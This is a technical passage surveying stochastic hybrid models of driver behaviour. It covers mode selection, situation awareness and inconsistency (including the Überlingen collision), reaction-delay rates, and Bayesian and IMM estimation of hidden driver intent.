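When a model does need modes, someone who knows the traffic situation usually lists them, and these lists vary. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) uses five modes: cruise, turn, deceleration, avoidance and recovery. Recovery, a return to a stable path after a sideways deviation, resembles ER's "returning". *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) uses only two modes for a driver who is changing lanes, low and high task difficulty. These modes change how strongly the driver responds or what speed the driver wants, rather than describing manoeuvres. Switching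 between them follows fixed rates in continuous time, as in a GSHS.

One way to test a list of driving modes is to ask drivers which mode they are in. Driggs-Campbell and Bajcsy (2015), in *Identifying Modes of Intent from Driver Behaviors in Dynamic Environments*, used three modes: lane keeping, preparing to change lane, and changing lane. Five people each drove a motion simulator for two hours on a straight two-lane road with up to three other cars. They pressed a button when they began preparing to change lane and a paddle when they began the change, producing about 200 labelled lane changes per driver.

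The middle mode, preparation, lasted three seconds on average, and during it drivers moved measurably closer to the side of their lane nearest the one they wanted. ER and EL have no such mode, since they start to signal and steer at the same moment. If EL signalled for three seconds before steering, ER would have three more seconds of warning, provided it was close enough to receive the signal.

Driggs-Campbell and Bajcsy then trained classifiers to identify the mode from the surrounding traffic, without using the driver's steering or pedals. For one driver, the classifiers were right on 87% to 90% of the test data, but a single model for all five drivers performed extremely poorly. Drivers can evidently share the same modes and still differ in what makes them switch. A GSHS for human traffic would therefore need triggers that vary by driver, for example through an extra variable, drawn at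 the start, that sets how cautious a driver is.

Traffic rules can also supply the modes. At a traffic light, the law defines both the violation and the period in which it can happen. Hoehener, Green and Del Vecchio, in *Stochastic Hybrid Models for Predicting the Behavior of Drivers Facing the Yellow-Light-Dilemma*, modelled a driver who sees the light turn yellow, using three modes: braking, coasting and waiting. Their model is a GSHS in which only the mode can jump. They left out accelerating because it happens after the light has turned green again, outside the period of interest. In the first two modes the speed $v$ follows

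$$dv = (a_1p + a_2v + b)\,dt + \sigma\,dW,$$

where $p$ is the position relative to the intersection. When the speed reaches zero, a forced jump puts the car in "waiting", where it stays.

Each mode has its own values of $a_1$, $a_2$, $b$ and $\sigma$, which Hoehener and colleagues fitted to simulator data. They had 1,534 approaches to a yellow light by 24 drivers and used half of them for fitting. The fitted $\sigma$ was nearly four times as large for braking (2.54) as for coasting (0.66), and a single noise level for all modes would hide this difference. The noise acts on the speed, so the problem with $dy/dt$ does not arise. The starting probabilities came from the same data. Of drivers who were 4.2 seconds from the stop line when the light changed, 93% braked, compared with 47% of those who were 2.8 seconds away.

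On the other half of the data, from different drivers, the model gave 5,301 predictions that put the upper bound on the chance of crossing on red above 95%. The car did cross in 98% of these cases. The pooled model probably worked here because braking and coasting are different motions, which show up in the car's speed within a few tenths of a second, while "preparing" is largely a state of the driver's mind. Another drawback of the yellow-light model's simplicity is that it has no transition between braking and coasting. It therefore cannot represent a driver who brakes and then decides to go through after all, which is the counterpart of ER's turning back.

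### Modes learned from data

Analytical models of lane changing often oversimplify the differences between drivers, according to *A Survey on Data-Driven Modeling of Human Drivers' Lane-Changing Decisions* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have therefore tried to identify the modes from recorded driving.

*A Stochastic Hybrid Framework for Driver Behavior Modeling* (Mahjoub, Toghi and Fallah, 2018) leaves the number of modes open. It uses a hierarchical Dirichlet process, a statistical model that can add a mode when the existing ones fit badly. The basic rule assigns each new observation to an existing mode with a probability proportional to the number of observations already there. After $n$ observations, the probability of opening a new mode is $c/(n+c)$ for some constant $c$, so new modes become rarer as data accumulate. A "sticky" version raises the probability of staying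 in the present mode, because the model otherwise tends to switch rapidly between nearly identical modes.

The method was applied to recorded trips in Ann Arbor, Michigan, but the evidence that it predicts well is weak. Over ten trips, with 60% of radio messages lost, it forecast speed better than a baseline that kept the last value received. Almost any model of motion should beat that baseline. The learned modes also have no names, so it is hard to say whether a given mode corresponds to anything a driver would recognise.

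More recent work keeps a known equation of motion and learns only how its parameters switch. Zhang, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior*, start from the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that gives a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car in front and the difference in speed between the two cars. Each mode has its own values of the formula's five parameters. A second set of hidden states describes the traffic around the car. They fitted the model to 100 pairs of cars on German highways, each observed for more than 50 seconds. With five modes, the parameters differed enough between modes to give each one a name: cautious following, aggressive following, congested cruising, steady-state following and high-speed seeking.

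Using such modes in a GSHS requires converting probabilities into rates. The fit gives the probability of staying in a mode from one 0.2-second step of the data to the next. A probability of 0.96 corresponds to leaving at a rate of 0.2 per second. This rate is constant for as long as the mode lasts, which was the wrong assumption for ER's reaction delay. According to Zhang and colleagues, the usual solution is a semi-Markov model, in which each mode has its own distribution of durations.

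Other methods group whole manoeuvres by similarity. *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (2026) sorts recorded trajectories into a chosen number of clusters and uses each cluster's share of the data as the prior probability of that mode. *Context-aware Attention-based Gaussian Mixture Models for Vehicular Trajectory Prediction* (2026) splits clusters until none has a variance above a limit. The modeller must still choose that limit, which determines the number of modes. *Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Model for Multimodal Highway Trajectory Prediction via DDIM Sampling* (2026) chooses the number of modes using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters.

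That criterion does not always give a clear number of modes. In *Urban Deceleration Behavior Modes Under Scene Context* (2026), a study of braking in city traffic, the score kept improving up to six modes, the largest number tried, and the study interprets this as overfitting. Another test, which repeats the clustering on resampled data and measures how well the results agree, favoured four modes, with agreement of 0.90 compared with 0.62 for six, where 1 means identical groupings. A third method, which looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones, found no clusters. *Physics-Informed Diffusion Models for Vehicle Speed Trajectory Generation* (2026) also found four driving regimes, which blend into one another. Modes of this kind divide a continuous range for convenience, and two modellers could reasonably divide it in different places. ER's modes are different because switching the target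 lane is a real discontinuity in the control program.

### How a bad choice shows

With too few modes, the fitted parameters do not describe any real driver. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only one mode, the maximum acceleration was 0.14 metres per second squared, at which a car would need well over two minutes to reach 20 metres per second. With five modes, it ranged from 0.07 for congested cruising to 0.90 for aggressive following. The unexplained part of the acceleration had a standard deviation of 0.40 with one mode and between 0.08 and 0.33 with five. A model with too few modes thus treats differences in behaviour as noise. This affects collision estimates because noise averages out over a few seconds, whereas aggressive driving persists.

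With too many modes, there is too little data to estimate the transition probabilities. Five driving modes and five traffic states make 25 combinations and 600 independent transition probabilities. The 100 pairs of cars supply at least 25,000 time steps, but drivers stay in the same mode for most of them, and only the steps at which the mode or traffic state changes show which combination comes next. The computing time for each pass through the data also grows with the square of the number of combinations.

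Wrong triggers make the model produce sequences of modes that cannot happen in reality. Zhang and colleagues use a prior distribution on the transition probabilities that favours no mode change over another, so the fit gives every change some probability, however small. Applied to ER, such a prior would let the car go from "going straight" to "returning" without having left its lane. The modeller can prevent this by setting the probabilities of impossible transitions to zero before fitting.

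Triggers can themselves be learned. *NOVA* (2026) searches for a formula that predicts whether a driver will move left, stay or move right within the next half second, using 18,380 decision events from two American highways. The probability of moving left has the form

$$p_{\text{left}} = \frac{e^{U_{\text{left}}}}{1 + e^{U_{\text{left}}} + e^{U_{\text{right}}}},$$

where the search finds $U_{\text{left}}$ and $U_{\text{right}}$ as functions of the motion of the surrounding vehicles. A GSHS can use this directly as a state-dependent jump rate, with a probability of 5% in half a second corresponding to a rate of about 0.1 per second. The conversion is valid only if drivers who stay in their lane are as common in the data as on the road.

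A model that fits the data well can still lack the mode that contributes most to collision risk. In the aircraft example, nearly all of the risk came from a situation that arose in 4.5 out of 10,000 encounters. The braking study had about 1,200 events. A behaviour that rare would appear about once in every two data sets of this size, and a clustering method would assign it to the common mode it most resembled. To estimate collision risk, the modeller has to add such a mode by hand.

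## Representing what each vehicle knows about the others

A misunderstanding between two road users is one of the rare situations that a modeller has to add by hand, because recorded trajectories show where cars went but not what their drivers believed about one another. The model needs variables for these beliefs and rules for how they change.

Models of this kind often start from the account of *situation awareness* that the human factors specialist Mica Endsley published in 1995. She distinguished three levels. At the first, a person perceives things in the surroundings, such as a flashing indicator on a car two lanes away. At the second, the person understands what they mean for the task, in this case that the car is heading for the same gap. At the third, the person predicts what will happen next, for example that the cars will touch in about five seconds.

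Endsley and W. M. Jones later defined *shared* awareness as the degree to which members of a team hold the same beliefs about whatever they need to have in common. By this definition, a pilot and an air traffic controller who both believe that an aircraft is at 9,000 metres when it is at 10,000 fully share their awareness, even though they are wrong. Blom and Sharpanskykh (2015), in *Modelling situation awareness relations in a multiagent system*, therefore compare each belief with the fact it refers to, and they allow agents to be machines as well as people.

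### Beliefs as pairs of state variables

In this framework every agent has a state with numbered elements. The awareness relation $S_i^k$ of agent $i$ regarding agent $k$ is a set of pairs $(s, r)$. Each pair means that element $s$ of agent $i$'s state represents element $r$ of agent $k$'s state. In the lane-change model, ER's relation regarding EL is

$$S_{ER}^{EL} = \{(6,1),\ (7,2),\ (8,3),\ (9,4)\}.$$

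ER's sixth variable represents EL's first variable, the position along the road. ER's next three variables represent EL's position across the road, heading and sideways speed. The relation specifies what each variable represents, but the variable's value may be wrong. ER's awareness of EL is correct at time $t$ if $x_{t,ER}(s) = x_{t,EL}(r)$ for all four pairs, where ER's variable $s$ represents EL's variable $r$.

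Awareness does not have to be mutual. For example, EL's relation regarding ER is empty. An agent can also hold beliefs about things that are not agents, such as an icy road, and about itself. A driver who thinks she is doing 100 kilometres an hour when she is doing 120 has a false belief about herself. ER cannot have this kind of false belief because its steering rule uses the car's exact position and motion. The elements that do not represent anything else form the *base state*. For ER, these are the five variables of its own motion and its clock.

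Two linked relations represent beliefs about beliefs. If $(s,r)$ is in $S_i^k$ and $(r,q)$ is in $S_k^j$, then element $s$ holds what agent $i$ thinks agent $k$ believes about agent $j$. When $j = i$, this covers thoughts such as "the other driver has seen me", which people rely on when they merge. ER has no variable for this, so it never counts on EL to give way.

Blom and Sharpanskykh let each element appear in only one pair of a relation. If one entry represented two facts and their values later differed, it would be unclear whether the entry was right. The rule makes some ordinary beliefs awkward to express. For example, a driver looking for a gap judges the distance between two cars. That distance is not an element of either car's state, so the modeller has to store both positions and compute the gap from them.

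### How beliefs change, and how they go wrong

Write $\sigma_{t,i}^k$ for everything agent $i$ believes about agent $k$ at time $t$. An update replaces it with

$$\sigma_{t,i}^k = f_{i,k}\left(x_{t-,i},\ x_{t-,k},\ \varepsilon_{t,i,k}\right),$$

where $t-$ is the instant just before the update and $\varepsilon$ is a random error. In a GSHS this is a jump, and the jump measure $R$ supplies the error. The function depends on both agents' states because what a driver sees of another car depends on where both cars are and on what the driver is doing.

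Blom and Sharpanskykh split the update into steps. The agent first makes an *observation* of the other agent or receives a *message* from it. *Interpretation* then turns the observation or message into a belief. These steps correspond to Endsley's first two levels. *Projection*, the third level, changes the agent's predictions and plans, which belong to its base state.

Observation and interpretation each have their own error term, and the errors have different causes. For example, a parked van might hide one side of a car that has its hazard lights on, so that another driver sees a single flashing lamp and takes it for a turn signal. The driver has observed the lamp correctly but misinterpreted it, so a better view of the same lamp would not help.

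A gap between belief and fact is less dangerous if the agent knows about it. Suppose ER puts EL's distance at 4.0 metres, give or take 0.3. If the real distance is 3.8 metres, ER's best guess is off, but ER has allowed for an error of that size. If the real distance is 3.5 metres, ER has ruled out the truth without realising it. Blom and Sharpanskykh call this second case an *inconsistency*. Formally, agent $i$'s awareness of agent $k$ is consistent if

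$$\text{Support}\{x_{t,i}(s)\} \supseteq \text{Support}\{x_{t,k}(r)\} \quad \text{for every pair } (s,r) \in S_i^k,$$

where the support of a belief is the set of values to which it gives some weight. An agent with a known gap can keep a margin or look again. An agent with an inconsistency has no reason to do either, so the error can last.

The definition suits beliefs expressed as intervals. A bell curve gives some weight to every value, so a belief in that form never counts as inconsistent, however wrong it is. A modeller who uses bell curves has to replace the support with a narrower set, such as the interval that holds 99.9% of the probability.

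### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. Blom and Sharpanskykh reconstructed the last five minutes before the collision with nine agents: the two aircraft, their crews, the collision avoidance system (TCAS) on each aircraft, the controller on duty, his conflict alert system, and the neighbouring control centre in Karlsruhe.

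| Time | Event | Who did not know what |
|---|---|---|
| 21:30:11 | The aircraft are 64 nautical miles apart at the same flight level, on crossing courses | Neither crew knows of the other aircraft; the controller has not noticed the conflict |
| 21:34:49 | With less than 5 nautical miles between the aircraft, the controller tells the Tupolev to descend | The Boeing's crew does not know of the instruction |
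| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend | Neither crew knows what TCAS has advised the other |
| 21:35:00 | The controller's alert system sounds an alarm | The controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing is descending, as TCAS advised | Neither the controller nor the Tupolev's crew knows this |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide | |

The situation improved for a while. Each crew saw the other aircraft before the two came too close, although in the dark and at that height neither could judge the other's altitude, course or speed, and both crews knew they couldn't. Then the controller noticed the conflict, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledged his instruction, so he and the crew agreed on what the Tupolev would do.

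The TCAS advisories created new inconsistencies, because each crew received information that the other did not have. The controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and TCAS now told them to climb. The flight manual required pilots to follow TCAS, but this crew was unaware of the rule and kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and also descended. Because of a communication failure, the controller did not learn that the Boeing was descending, so he had no reason to change his instruction.

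An inconsistency spreads because people act on it. The Tupolev's crew held a false belief about a rule, so they continued a manoeuvre the Boeing's crew did not expect. Air traffic control at Karlsruhe had seen the conflict but could not get through because the telephone system was faulty. The aircraft collided 43 seconds after the controller's instruction.

Blom and Sharpanskykh also count an inconsistency in Karlsruhe's awareness of the controller. This is debatable, since Karlsruhe was trying to warn him and must have suspected that he had not noticed. A larger limitation is that the official investigation had already established what each person knew. The framework organises those findings, but the case does not test whether it can predict an accident. To predict one, a modeller has to assign a probability to each possible failure before anything has happened.

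### ER's copy of EL

Zaker and colleagues use the framework for prediction. Four of vehicle ER's ten continuous variables are its copy of vehicle EL's motion. ER also holds a copy of EL's mode, which indicates whether EL is signalling.

The collision ellipse around each car has half-axes of $\sqrt2/2$ times the car's length and width, which come to 3.19 and 1.14 metres. Awareness begins when two larger ellipses, scaled up by a factor $\mu_r$, touch. All the ellipses are aligned with the road, so only the distances between the cars' centres matter, $\Delta x$ along the road and $\Delta y$ across it. Define

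$$\rho = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta x}{6.38}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta y}{2.28}\right)^2},$$

with distances in metres. The cars collide when $\rho$ falls to 1, and ER becomes aware of EL when $\rho$ falls to $\mu_r$. A program can therefore check both events without computing where the ellipses intersect.

Zaker and colleagues tried five values of $\mu_r$, from 1.5825 to 1.7375.

| Position of the cars | Awareness begins at | Collision at |
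|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 3.60 to 3.96 m | 2.28 m |
| One behind the other | 10.1 to 11.1 m | 6.38 m |

The sideways range is very short. Two cars driving normally in neighbouring lanes are 3.5 metres apart, so ER notices EL only when EL is almost as close as a car in the next lane would be. A real camera or radio link should detect EL from two lanes away, so the range makes more sense as a stand-in for late detection. The collision probability is very sensitive to this range.

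The published transition graph has no arrow for the start of awareness, but a program needs one. When awareness starts, a forced jump should fill the copy with EL's current values and, if EL is signalling, set the clock to zero. This jump should happen only once per encounter, because noise could otherwise move the cars back and forth across the boundary and restart ER's reaction each time.

### The reaction delay

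ER reaches the first level of awareness in Endsley's framework once it has the copy. It reaches the second after the reaction delay, when it enters the mode "aware". The third level is the calculation of the time-to-collision. The mode "aware" therefore starts later than awareness as the framework defines it.

ER's reaction rate follows from the Rayleigh density of the delay $s$:

$$p(s) = \frac{s}{\mu_d^2}\,e^{-s^2/(2\mu_d^2)}.$$

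Suppose ER has not reacted after $\eta$ seconds. The probability that it reacts within the next short time $dt$ is the probability that the delay ends in that interval, divided by the probability that it has lasted this long:

$$\lambda(\eta)\,dt = \frac{p(\eta)\,dt}{\int_\eta^\infty p(s)\,ds} = \frac{(\eta/\mu_d^2)\,e^{-\eta^2/(2\mu_d^2)}\,dt}{e^{-\eta^2/(2\mu_d^2)}} = \frac{\eta}{\mu_d^2}\,dt.$$

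The exponentials cancel when the delay's probability density at $\eta$ is divided by the probability that the delay lasts longer than $\eta$. With $\mu_d = 0.6$ seconds, the resulting rate is $\eta/0.36$ per second, so it reaches one per second after 0.36 seconds and five per second after 1.8 seconds. The same division turns any other delay distribution into a rate, such as one fitted to measured reaction times.

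The mean delay is the area under the curve $e^{-\eta^2/(2\mu_d^2)}$, which is $\mu_d\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or 0.75 seconds for $\mu_d = 0.6$ seconds. Anyone who reuses the model with a measured mean delay has to convert it to $\mu_d$. A mean of 0.6 seconds, for example, gives $\mu_d = 0.48$ seconds. Using 0.6 as the parameter instead would overstate the probability of a delay longer than 2.5 seconds, about the time ER has at the shortest awareness range, by a factor of about 140, from 1.2 in a million to 1.7 in ten thousand.

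### How little ER can get wrong

ER's copy of EL's state is almost perfect. It contains no measurement error and follows EL's real steering, so it differs from the real state only because of the weak noise that moves EL but not the copy. Because the copy is a single value with no margin, even this difference formally counts as an inconsistency. But the modeller could delete the four copied variables, let ER use EL's real state, and get practically the same collision probability.

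The copy's four variables become useful once the copy can be wrong. Suppose that in one encounter out of a thousand ER misreads EL's indicator and treats EL as going straight throughout. Modelling this requires only a small change to the jump measure, so that when awareness begins, ER copies EL's true mode with probability 0.999 and the mode "going straight" with probability 0.001. In the second case, ER's reaction rate stays at zero and the cars collide, because Zaker and colleagues chose parameters that produce a collision when ER is unaware. The collision probability would then be at least about one in a thousand, which is five times the highest published estimate and more than 1,800 times the lowest.

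Among the continuous variables, an error in course can matter more than an error in position. When ER detects EL, each car is moving forward at 20 metres per second and sideways at about 0.35, so its course is only one degree off the direction of the road. If ER's copy of EL's state missed that one degree, EL would seem to be driving straight on. ER would then calculate a time-to-collision of about eleven seconds instead of five and a half and, with a threshold of ten, would continue its lane change. An error of half a metre in EL's sideways position would change the time-to-collision by less than a second, and ER would still turn back. A modeller adding errors to this copy should therefore start with the indicator and the course.

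### The cost of awareness

If every car tracks every other car as ER tracks EL, each of $n$ cars has five variables of its own, plus four copied variables and a clock for each of the other $n-1$ cars. This gives $5n$ variables per car and $5n^2$ in all. If each car also estimates every other car's four-variable copies, these beliefs about beliefs add $4n(n-1)^2$ variables.

| Cars | Own motion only | With copies and clocks | With beliefs about beliefs as well |
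|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 28 |
| 5 | 25 | 125 | 445 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 3,740 |

The number of mode combinations grows even faster. If each of $n$ cars has five modes and keeps a copy of every other car's mode, there are $5^{n^2}$ combinations, or 625 for two cars and about $3 \times 10^{17}$ for five, although many of them can never occur.

This is manageable in simulation, because a single run stores only the current value of each variable, and 125 numbers take up little memory. It is much harder for methods that divide the state space into a grid. With ten intervals per variable, a model of two cars that track each other already needs $10^{20}$ cells for each combination of modes.

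If each car tracks only its nearest neighbours, the number of variables grows in proportion to the number of cars, $n$. Ten cars that each track two others need 150 variables instead of 500. The modeller then needs a rule for when a car replaces one neighbour with another. Blom and Sharpanskykh keep each relation fixed over time to simplify the notation, so their framework has no such rule.

### Beliefs that include doubt

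A car whose information may be wrong can act more safely if it also tracks how uncertain that information is. Kröger and Fränzle (2022), in *Bayesian Hybrid Automata*, show how leaving this out affects a safety analysis. In their first example, a car approaches a parked car that may stick out into its lane. At each time step, the approaching car measures the parked car's position across the road, with a normally distributed error, and either drives on or stops.

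They compare three conventional models of this car. One ignores measurement error, which makes the car appear perfectly safe. Another assumes the worst possible error within some limit, so the car either risks a collision, if its safety margin is too small, or may wait forever behind a parked car it could have passed. The third draws a random error for each measurement, and the car bases each decision on the latest measurement alone. Every measurement then has the same chance of misleading the car into moving forward a little, so over a long enough time it is practically certain to hit an obstacle that blocks its way.

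Real engineers combine the measurements. A Kalman filter, the standard method for doing so, keeps an estimate $\hat y$ and its precision $\rho$, which is one divided by the variance. A new measurement $m$ with precision $\rho_m$ changes them to

$$\hat y' = \frac{\rho\,\hat y + \rho_m m}{\rho + \rho_m}, \qquad \rho' = \rho + \rho_m.$$

After 100 equally good measurements, the typical error is a tenth of what it is after one. The car moves only while it estimates at least a 90% probability that it can pass. In 3,000 simulated runs, Kröger and Fränzle found that when the way was clear, the car with the filter passed earlier than the car without it. When the way was blocked, the car with the filter almost always stopped permanently, and its collision probability levelled off at a low value instead of climbing.

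This belief consists of two numbers, so it fits into a GSHS. ER could represent EL's position in the same way, as an estimate and a precision. This becomes difficult when the other vehicle makes its own decisions. In the second example, two ships meet in a narrow channel. One turns towards the left or right bank depending on its exact position across the channel, which the other ship can measure only roughly. The observing ship must therefore split its bell curve for that position at the point where the decision changes. One piece then moves left and the other right, and every further decision can split the pieces again.

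In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a GSHS, which has a fixed number of variables in each mode, can only approximate the belief. Kröger and Fränzle suggest using a large set of sample positions, each moving according to the other ship's rules. Every simulated run would then need its own set of samples. Kröger and Fränzle also merge pieces that belong to the same mode, but the merged curve does not always have a simple formula.

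Kröger and Fränzle's formal definition covers only one-way observation, so it excludes two drivers who watch each other. It also requires the observed vehicle to have constant velocity within each mode and to make decisions without randomness. When ER watches an EL that ignores it, the observation is one-way, but EL's noise and curved path do not fit the definition. In 2022, Kröger and Fränzle knew of no tool that could verify such models automatically.

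### Beliefs as sets, shared between vehicles

Sets are an alternative to probabilities. *Shared Situational Awareness using Hybrid Zonotopes with Confidence Metric* (Narri, Glunt and colleagues, 2026) considers a truck whose view of a pedestrian is blocked by a parked van. Another truck and a roadside camera can see the pedestrian and send what they detect. For each sensor, the method keeps a region that should contain the pedestrian. At every step, it enlarges this region by the distance a person could have walked, then intersects it with the region from the new measurement.

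If two sensors place a pedestrian in regions that do not overlap, at least one sensor must be wrong. In Blom and Sharpanskykh's terms, sharing this information turns an inconsistency into a known gap. Earlier set-based methods kept only the overlap, so a conflict left them with an empty set and no estimate of the pedestrian's position. Narri and colleagues keep all the regions and give each a confidence, equal to the region's area after the measurement divided by its area before. Where regions overlap, the method adds their confidences and divides the sum by the number of sensors.

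In data recorded on a test track of the truck maker Scania, the camera had been following the pedestrian for some seconds and had a confidence of 0.90. The second truck had only just detected the pedestrian, so its confidence was 0.01, and the combined value was about 0.45. Shortly afterwards both were 0.88. A computing step took 0.094 seconds on average, just fast enough for the ten messages per second that the trucks send.

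The confidence measures how consistent a sensor is with its own earlier measurements, not how accurate it is, so a camera with a constant offset is perfectly consistent. A precise first measurement gets a low confidence because it greatly shrinks the region, while a vague one that rules nothing out gets a confidence of 1. If three sensors with a confidence of 1 place the pedestrian in three separate places, the combined confidence is 0.33 in each, which falls in the lowest band of the example braking rule that Narri and colleagues use in simulation. In their simulation with one biased sensor, the truck still stopped before the crossing. The confidence values are not probabilities, so a modeller cannot use them directly to calculate a collision probability.

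*SymAware* (Casablanca, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Python framework for simulating groups of agents. It defines an agent's awareness at each time step as a belief about the state, an intent, a measure of uncertainty and a measure of risk. The belief can be a set, a distribution or a single value. For ER, the belief would be its copy of EL, the intent would come from EL's indicator, the uncertainty would be zero, and the risk could be the time-to-collision.

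SymAware handles perception, communication, uncertainty, risk and control in separate program components, so a user can replace a perfect sensor with a poor one without changing the steering rule. That would make it easy to test the case of the misread indicator. The user still has to supply the function that updates awareness, which is the hard part of the problem. SymAware also works in discrete time, so ER's reaction delay would have to be a whole number of time steps.

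### Misjudging what another driver wants

Two drivers can know each other's position exactly and still misjudge what the other is trying to do. *Hypergame-based Cognition Modeling and Intention Interpretation for Human-Driven Vehicles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) models this misjudgement with a *hypergame*, a game in which the players have different ideas of what game they are playing. Each vehicle minimises a weighted sum of the squares of its steering, its acceleration and its deviations from its planned path and speed, and the weights describe its driving style. The human driver recognises only the general style of each automated car, such as "comfort-oriented", and assumes the typical weights for that style instead of the car's real ones.

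Hypergames have levels, as beliefs about beliefs do. At level 0, everyone knows the true game. At level 1, each player has a private version and does not suspect that the others' versions differ. At level 2, some players know that the versions differ. Here the automated cars work out what the human expects them to do, use that to predict the human's path, and plan their own.

Chen and colleagues prove that this leads to a stable outcome if the automated cars know the human's true weights. No automated car can do better by changing only its own plan, and the human could gain at most $L\epsilon_c$ by doing the same, where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest difference between a car's real weights and the typical ones, and $L$ is a positive constant. Since the theorem gives no value for $L$, a designer cannot use it to work out how much misjudgement is tolerable in practice.

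In simulations with one human driver and three automated cars on a two-lane road, all the vehicles reached their destinations without breaking a constraint in every run where the cars used the full method. In 1,000 runs without it, the success rate was low, even when the cars' estimate of the human's weights was nearly right. Chen and colleagues conclude that the cars failed because they did not allow for the human's mistaken view of them. The low success rate when the estimate was nearly right supports this. But the simulated human behaved exactly as the method assumes, so the full method's success is weak evidence of how it would perform with real drivers. Breaking any constraint counted as a failure, so a failed run did not necessarily involve a collision.

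A GSHS can represent this kind of misjudgement with little added complexity. The human's mistaken estimate of another car's weights stays constant during an encounter, so the modeller can sample it once at the start of each run and have the human's steering rule use it in place of the real weights. With six weights per car, this adds six constants for each car the human misjudges, and none of them needs an equation of motion.

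## Inferring intent that is not announced

In the lane-change model by Zaker and colleagues, ER reads EL's intent from EL's mode and indicator, so it doesn't need to infer it. If EL changed lanes without signalling, its intent would be a *hidden mode*, one that other vehicles cannot observe and must estimate from EL's motion. The estimate is a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each mode EL might be in.

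### Updating a belief

ER can revise its belief whenever it takes a new reading, such as a measurement of EL's sideways speed. Let $b_{k-1}(i)$ be the probability of mode $i$ after $k-1$ readings, and let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that EL switches from mode $i$ to mode $j$ before the next reading. ER starts by *predicting* EL's mode at the time of that reading:

$$\bar b_k(j) = \sum_i p_{ij}\, b_{k-1}(i).$$

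The sum covers every way in which EL could have arrived in mode $j$. It is valid if the next mode depends only on the present one. ER then *corrects* the prediction with the new reading $z_k$. Bayes' rule multiplies each predicted probability by the likelihood $L_j(z_k)$, which is the probability density of that reading in mode $j$. Finally, ER *normalises* the results by dividing them by their total, so that they add up to one:

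$$b_k(j) = \frac{L_j(z_k)\,\bar b_k(j)}{\sum_\ell L_\ell(z_k)\,\bar b_k(\ell)}.$$

The likelihood depends only on the latest reading if the errors in successive readings are independent. ER can then discard the old readings, because the belief already contains all their information about EL's present mode.

As an invented example, suppose EL is either keeping its lane or changing lane, and at each step switches to the other with probability 0.05. ER's readings of EL's sideways speed are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second. Their mean is 0 when EL keeps its lane and 0.5 metres per second when it changes lane. ER initially gives a lane change a probability of 0.10, then reads 0.3 metres per second three times in a row.

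The prediction raises 0.10 to $0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.14$. The reading is a little closer to 0.5 than to 0, so its likelihood is higher for changing lane (1.21) than for keeping lane (0.65). The new probability of a lane change is

$$\frac{0.14 \times 1.21}{0.14 \times 1.21 + 0.86 \times 0.65} = 0.23.$$

| Reading | Lane-change probability, predicted | After the reading |
|---|---|---|
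| First | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Second | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Third | 0.41 | 0.56 |

If the readings stayed at 0.3, the probability would pass 0.9 at the eighth reading and level off at 0.94. It would never reach 1, because each prediction shifts some probability back to lane keeping.

These readings are realistic for EL, which moves sideways at about 0.35 metres per second when ER detects it, but collecting them takes time. At ten readings a second, waiting until a lane change is more likely than not would use 0.3 of the 2.5 seconds that ER has at the shortest awareness range. That would raise the chance of reacting too late from 1.7 to 12 in ten thousand. Waiting until the probability of a lane change reaches 0.9 would take 0.8 seconds and raise that chance to nearly 200 in ten thousand.

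In a GSHS, this belief adds one continuous variable to ER's state. The variable stays constant between readings and jumps to a new value at each reading. If the new value exceeds a chosen threshold, the same jump can start ER's reaction clock.

### When each mode has its own motion

In the example, the expected reading depended only on EL's present mode. Usually it also depends on EL's position and speed, which ER must also estimate and which depend on EL's earlier modes. If the motion in every mode is linear with normally distributed noise, a Kalman filter gives the exact estimate for any one sequence of modes. But with $N$ modes and $k$ readings there are $N^k$ possible sequences, or about 200 trillion for three modes and thirty readings.

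A practical filter therefore has to drop or merge sequences. Henk Blom and Yaakov Bar-Shalom published the standard merging method in 1988, the *interacting multiple model* (IMM) filter. It runs one Kalman filter for each mode and repeats three operations at every step:

1. It gives each filter a new starting estimate, which is a weighted average of all the filters' latest estimates. The weight of filter $i$ in the starting estimate for mode $j$ is $p_{ij}b_{k-1}(i)/\bar b_k(j)$, the probability that EL was in mode $i$ given that it is now in mode $j$.
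2. Each filter predicts the next reading with its own equations of motion, then uses the actual reading to correct its estimate.
3. The Bayesian update revises the mode probabilities. The likelihood of each mode depends on how far the reading was from that filter's prediction.

With the numbers from the example's first step, the lane-changing filter would start from a weighted average of its own latest estimate (68%) and the lane-keeping filter's (32%). If the two filters put EL's sideways speed at 0.4 and 0.1 metres per second, the starting value is 0.30. The variance of the new estimate includes the disagreement between the two values, so the average does not understate the uncertainty. However, averaging loses the shape of the distribution, because it merges two separate peaks, one for each possible past, into a single broad bell curve.

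### Three kinds of driver at an intersection

Knowing a driver's intent can still leave much of the driver's behaviour open. Yong, Zhu and Frazzoli (2016), in *Simultaneous Mode, Input and State Estimation for Switched Linear Stochastic Systems*, model an automated car B that meets a human-driven car A at a four-way intersection. Car A obeys

$$\ddot x_A = -0.1\,\dot x_A + d,$$

where $x_A$ is its position relative to the crossing point and $d$ is the acceleration its driver chooses. Car B does not know $d$, but what $d$ can be depends on the driver's intent:

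- An inattentive driver ignores car B, and $d$ can be any signal at all.
- A cautious driver stops at the intersection, with $d = -2x_A - 4\dot x_A$.
- A malicious driver tries to cause a collision, with $d = 2(x_B - x_A) + 4(\dot x_B - \dot x_A)$.

The speed measurements also have an unknown bias that changes over time. Car B therefore has to jointly estimate the mode, the unknown inputs and the state of both cars.

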